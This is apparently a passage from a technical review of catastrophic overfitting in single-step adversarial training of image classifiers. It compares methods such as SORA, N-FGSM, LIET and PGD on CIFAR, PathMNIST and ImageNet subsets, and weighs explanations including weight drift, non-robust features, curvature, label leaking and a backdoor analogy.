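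### SORA compared with N-FGSM and PGD

On the CIFAR datasets, adapting the step brings little benefit. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 43.95% | 43.83% | 46.15% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 45.26% | 44.96% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 21.75% | 21.56% | 22.88% |

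SORA's networks were about one percentage point more accurate on clean images, but N-FGSM's were at least as robust. This is unsurprising for CIFAR-10, where SORA almost always selected its longest step.

The difference was much larger on PathMNIST, the dataset of tissue images, where N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA had 35.5%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM had 15.5% and SORA had 18.6%. SORA was also eight percentage points more accurate on clean ImageNet-100 images.

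Some of the PathMNIST result comes from using the same settings for each method on every dataset. When Teymourian and colleagues halved N-FGSM's step size, its PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 18.8% to 37.1%, compared with 45.6% for SORA. But the same change lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's main advantage is therefore that it finds a suitable step size without a separate search.

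Their review also describes a 2025 method that sets each image's step according to how similar the noise is to the gradient direction, but they did not include it in their experiments.

### The remaining gap under AutoAttack

The broadest comparison is Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, which covers more than 20 methods trained with the same networks and schedules. It does not include SORA. Its strongest recent single-step method is LIET, from 2025, which removes label information during training to prevent the collapse. Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar problem, label leaking, in 2016. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with training time in minutes in parentheses.

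| Dataset | N-FGSM | LIET | PGD with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.8% (32) | 50.0% (43) | 50.5% (117) |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9% (34) | 26.6% (39) | 26.9% (117) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.8% (136) | 19.9% (191) | 19.8% (476) |

On these datasets, the best single-step method scores within about half a point of PGD training and takes less than half the time. N-FGSM is simpler and faster but trails PGD by one to three points. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's developers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

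The ranking of training methods depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, LIET scored 1.8 points higher than PGD training under 50-step PGD but 0.5 points lower under AutoAttack. The choice of attack also matters at large radii such as 16/255, where N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.7% in de Jorge and colleagues' PGD test and 19.0% under AutoAttack.

The near-tie may not extend to other kinds of images. On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.5% with a PreActResNet-18, the best of the four single-step results that Teymourian and colleagues highlight for that network. Ten-step PGD training reached 50.7% with a similar ResNet-18, about 15 points higher.

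## What triggers catastrophic overfitting

Noise, gradient penalties and adaptive steps can all prevent catastrophic overfitting, but their success doesn't explain why a robust network suddenly loses its robustness. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training images, the FGSM perturbations and the network's weights. Pan (2026) tracked the weights through a collapse at much shorter intervals than an ordinary training log records.

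### Two copies of the network

Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with zero-start FGSM at radius 8/255, using the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark, and saved two networks every 100 batches. One had the current training weights w. The other had their moving average w̄, which the benchmark updates after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w.

The average reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs.

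Validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Measured at shorter intervals, it fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

Much of that resistance is delay, because the average moves only about 5% of the way toward the new weights in 100 batches. But delay may not explain all of it. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven they never collapsed. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could examine.

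The network lost its robustness on some images earlier than on others. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Before the collapse, the median gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score was 1.02 on these images and 1.62 on the others. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second run, with a rank correlation of 0.48. We would expect this pattern if the boundary moved inward and reached the nearest images first, although the gap in scores is only a rough measure of an image's distance from the boundary.

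### How much the training loss changes

To find out why training did not reverse the change, Pan measured the loss along straight lines between the two copies of the weights:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1.

Pan used 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point tested. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. But on the lines from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD, with the sharpest drop starting at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

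Gradient descent moves the weights along a direction v in proportion to the slope of the loss in that direction. If the slope is nearly zero, training barely moves the weights along v, even to bring them back after they drift. Pan concludes that random variation between batches lets the weights drift out of the robust region.

The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it seem. The benchmark uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.64 instead of 1. The loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan measured this smoothed loss, a 7.5% change is between 0.11 and 0.17, or up to a fifth of the range from 1.44 to 2.30.

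Each line also starts at the averaged weights rather than the training weights from just before the collapse. Averaging often lowers the loss, which could hide a drop in loss caused by the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's zero-start run, accuracy under FGSM doubled during the collapse, and in their four-filter network the FGSM loss decreased, so the collapse probably did lower the training loss in those runs.

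### Resetting the weights

As a remedy, Pan tests the network under PGD after each epoch and replaces its weights with their average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best. Pan tried this on another one-step method, which penalizes differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did under this rule. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the rule was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with averaged weights.

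Only one of the four protected runs needed a reset, which weakens the comparison. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Repeating training with the same random seed provides better evidence.

| Change to the run | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| No resets | 7.5% |
| Reset after a drop of more than 8 points | 50.6% |
| Reset after a drop of more than 10 points | 7.9% |
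| Reset at epoch 18, without testing for a drop | 50.0% |

The runs with thresholds of 8 and 10 points were identical through epoch 18. The higher threshold delayed the reset by one epoch, and by then the average included too much of the change. This is causal evidence that moving the weights back can stop a collapse, even with the same attack and loss, but it does not establish that random drift started the collapse.

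Resets also failed for plain FGSM, whose collapse Pan had recorded in detail. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark result from keeping the best averaged network. Pan explains this by a persistent bias in the drift during plain FGSM training, which drags the average along. But a persistent bias pushes in one direction, so random drift cannot be the whole cause for plain FGSM.

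Pan's argument for why the average resists an unbiased drift also has a gap. Pan describes a random walk, whose mean squared size after T steps is σ²T, but gives its average a mean squared size of order σ²/T, which would be right for independent displacements. The average of a random walk over all T steps has a mean squared size of about σ²T/3, so it also drifts, with a root-mean-square size about 58% of the walk's.

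A network trained with plain FGSM can regain its robustness if its training examples include the errors that FGSM misses. Li and colleagues also tried their temporary switch to PGD in FGSM training with a zero start. The network repeatedly lost and regained its robustness, and it stayed usable after a random-start run without PGD had collapsed permanently.

Pan's account predicts that the boundary can move toward the images while the loss at the FGSM points barely changes, but it does not predict a particular boundary shape, such as a fold. A steady fall in the training loss along the path to the collapsed network would be evidence against this account, and the earlier zero-start runs suggest that such a fall can happen.

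### Inducing a collapse with added features

If something pushes the weights toward a collapse, it may come from the data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* by changing the training images so that FGSM training collapsed at radii where it normally works. They added a fixed pattern v(y) to every image of class y:

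x̃ = x + β v(y).

Each pattern consists of broad light and dark areas, with every pixel value either +1 or −1. The strength β sets how much the pattern changes each pixel. The patterns identify the classes perfectly and are easy to learn, but an attacker can hide a pattern when β is small.

A two-class example shows when the pattern is enough for robustness. Let the patterns be u and −u, where u has length one, and let γ be the largest magnitude of any original image's component along u. If β is larger than γ, a linear classifier that uses only this component labels every image correctly. Its boundary is a plane at least β − γ from every image, so the classifier resists any perturbation with a smaller Euclidean length. To resist larger perturbations, a network also has to use the original content of the images.

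The experiments used PreActResNet-18 networks trained on modified CIFAR-10 images at radii of 4/255 and 6/255. When β, the strength of the added patterns, was much smaller than the radius, the network ignored the patterns and was as robust as on the original images. When β was much larger, the network used only the patterns and was highly robust. When β was close to the radius, FGSM training led to catastrophic overfitting.

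They then tested what the networks had learned by removing the patterns from the test images or giving the images patterns from other classes. At β = 8/255 and a radius of 6/255, the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original content, while a network with ordinary training used only the patterns. The FGSM-trained network also used both at first, but it relied on the patterns alone after it collapsed around the eighth epoch.

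In the most informative control, the researchers removed from each original image every component that overlapped with the patterns. FGSM training then did not collapse at any strength or radius they had tried before. This suggests that the collapse depends on the overlap as well as on the presence of an easy feature. They also induced collapses with random patterns, a larger network and four other image datasets, so the effect is not specific to one pattern or dataset.

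### Curvature before the collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured input curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. On the modified images, curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then leveled off under PGD but rose sharply again under FGSM during catastrophic overfitting, ending 100 times higher than in the PGD-trained network. With the overlap removed, curvature stayed low under both methods.

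*Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-Robust Features* shows that adding easily classified patterns to training images can trigger catastrophic overfitting. The paper explains this as a side effect of learning to be robust. To resist attacks, the network has to combine the added patterns with the original image content, which requires a more nonlinear function. PGD training limits the resulting curvature, but in FGSM training it grows until the single-step attack no longer finds effective adversarial examples. The network then no longer needs the harder features of the original images and returns to relying on the added patterns.

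A further test supports this order of events. Simple classifiers were trained to recognize the original CIFAR-10 images from each network's internal features. Their accuracy rose along with curvature during PGD training. During FGSM training, it rose at a similar rate until the collapse and then declined.

If this account is right, the boundary should bend before the network loses its robustness, and it should bend most where the network has to combine features. It would count against the account if a network lost its robustness on data where one simple feature is enough for robustness, or if it did so without an earlier rise in curvature.

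The added patterns are strong causal evidence that the data can trigger a collapse. These experiments alone leave the role of curvature less certain, because removing the overlap changed both the curvature and what the network had to learn. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had intervened on curvature more directly with GradAlign, which keeps the gradient's direction stable and prevents the collapse.

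Whether ordinary collapses start in the same way is less certain. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, curvature rose in the same two phases, but this is only a correlation. Removing fine detail from the images gives better evidence, because at 8/255 it raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same filtered images. At 16/255, FGSM training still collapsed, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

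*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks almost completely lose the features that several classes share. This loss is consistent with the return to easier features, but it could equally be a consequence of the collapse.

### Reading the label from the perturbation

A network may also learn to use the FGSM perturbation as a clue to the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues suspected this in 2016 and named the effect label leaking. He, Li and colleagues tested it in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023). They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network predicted the random label.

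FGSM changes an image to raise the loss on the label it is given, so a normal network should then predict that label less than 10% of the time. A collapsed ResNet-18 predicted it more than 90% of the time at a radius of 16/255. At 8/255, the rate reached only about 40%.

For one image, He and colleagues computed a separate FGSM perturbation for each of the ten classes and increased its size. As each perturbation grew, the probability of its class first fell and then rose again near the full step. The space around the image therefore contained several separate regions, each classified with the label used to compute the perturbation that reached it. A single fold between the clean image and its usual FGSM point is only part of the decision boundary's shape.

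A network's ability to detect these perturbations can depend on a very small part of it. He and colleagues removed one of the 64 first-layer channels from a collapsed ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. When they set the channel's weights to zero and continued training, the network regained its robustness to PGD for some epochs. This is causal evidence that the channel helped keep the network collapsed.

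### The comparison with backdoors

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares collapsed networks with backdoored ones. A backdoored network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small added pattern, and then predicts a class the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and that a collapsed network processes this trigger separately from the image's content.

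To test this, they kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class during training and added a loss term that favors perturbations that differ from their class average. This should prevent a stable trigger from forming. When they trained a ResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.8% with the term and 0.0% without it. The term also prevented collapses in another network, on CIFAR-100, and with a second one-step method.

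This intervention shows that the added term can stop the collapse, but the term may not work by removing triggers. The sign function has no useful derivative, so the term can affect the weights only through a smooth substitute for that function. Training would then adjust the input gradients directly, and other penalties on those gradients prevent collapses without targeting triggers.

Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with strong triggers. Class-specific triggers should make the FGSM perturbations for different classes easier to tell apart, but the perturbations formed distinct groups in a stable network and overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues say that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation for one of their training methods.

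They derive two kinds of remedy from the comparison:

- **Fine-tuning on clean images.** After a collapse, they trained the network for one epoch on clean images before returning to adversarial training. All three random-start runs that updated every layer ended robust. When they updated only the first layers, all three collapsed again. Zhao and colleagues warn that even successful fine-tuning tends to give only temporary relief.
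- **Penalizing unusually large weights.** Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average magnitude in their layer. The penalty is negligible for most weights but grows exponentially once the distance exceeds about ten times that average. All three random-start runs remained stable, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.7%. Ordinary weight decay did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights gave unstable results.

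The weight penalty also helped with "unlearnable" images, which contain added patterns meant to keep a network from learning their real content. It raised accuracy on clean images from 10.1% to 86.5% when the patterns had strength 6/255, but accuracy reached only 46.6% at 8/255. Because the same penalty helps with both unlearnable images and catastrophic overfitting, the two problems may both involve a few very large weights, though they do not necessarily have the same cause.

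Collapses also occur without this kind of trigger. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli produced one by training with single DeepFool steps. Longer steps still caused more errors in that network, so it had not learned to treat them as a sign of the correct label.

### Early and late layers

If a small part of the network responds to the perturbation, we should be able to locate that part. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the first layers of a PreActResNet-18 changed earliest and most. The largest singular values of these layers' weights, which measure how much a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled during the collapse. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points, while doing the same in the last layers had less effect.

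Pan found most of the change in the later layers. The eight largest weight groups in those layers accounted for 58% of the squared change. But the last two stages of a ResNet-18 contain more than 90% of its weights, so the 58% does not show that individual weights there changed more or mattered more. Restoring the 20% of weight groups that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

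The interventions suggest that a collapsed network's resistance to FGSM and its vulnerability to PGD are different effects. A few weights in the early layers can account for much of the resistance to FGSM, but removing them barely restores resistance to PGD. In Lin and colleagues' network, removing the largest 10% of early-layer weights raised accuracy under PGD to only 2.65%. The loss of PGD robustness seems to depend on changes throughout the network.

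*Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) looked at a network's internal features instead of its weights. It found that penalties reducing the difference between the network's responses to clean and attacked images could prevent a collapse, while penalties increasing that difference could induce one. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't explain what makes the responses diverge in ordinary training.

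### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, propose another cause. They estimate how many pixel values contribute substantially to the loss gradient g as

(‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

The participation ratio measures roughly how many pixel values a gradient is spread over. If 30 values have equal gradients and the rest have none, the ratio is 30. FGSM changes a pixel value by the full radius even if its gradient is almost zero, so when the gradient is concentrated in a few values, many of the changes are large but do little to increase the loss. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that this combination of concentrated gradients and full-radius changes causes catastrophic overfitting.

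Experiments with one-step attacks limited the size of the perturbation δ using the norm ‖δ‖ₚ, with different values of p. At p = 2, this limits straight-line length, and as p grows it approaches the usual limit on each pixel. Low values of p prevented catastrophic overfitting but gave less robustness, while values of 32 or more only delayed it.

Lowering p changes the attack directly, but it also shortens the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the longest perturbation at p = 32 is about 78% as long as an FGSM perturbation at the same radius. At 8/255, that equals an FGSM step of about 6.2/255, close to the largest radius at which zero-start training works without early stopping. Shorter perturbations could therefore explain much of the effect, even if concentrated gradients play no role.

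### Rival causes or successive stages

The feature and trigger explanations are compatible if they apply at different times. Combining features can make the loss so curved that FGSM no longer finds errors, and the network can then learn to predict the label from the perturbation. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this order, because the share of random labels that the network predicted rose gradually as training continued after the collapse.

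The boundary also starts to change before robustness disappears. In Pan's three runs, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. Teymourian and colleagues found a shorter warning period of about 50 batches. Their plots show the boundary starting to wrap around a clean image and its FGSM version while the network still labels the points between them correctly.

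Weight drift describes how the network moves from one state to the other, so it can be compatible with either explanation. The disagreement is over whether training pushes the weights in that direction. Pan's three runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which looks more like a push than random drift, although the shared learning-rate schedule could also have set the timing. A better test would be to restart training several times from one checkpoint saved before the collapse, with the batches in a different order each time. If training pushes the weights, they should move in a similar direction in every run, which random drift should not produce.

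The equivalent test for triggers would extract them from a collapsed network and add them to the training images of a healthy network. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether this would cause a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did cause one with their patterns, so there is stronger evidence that features can start a collapse than that triggers can.
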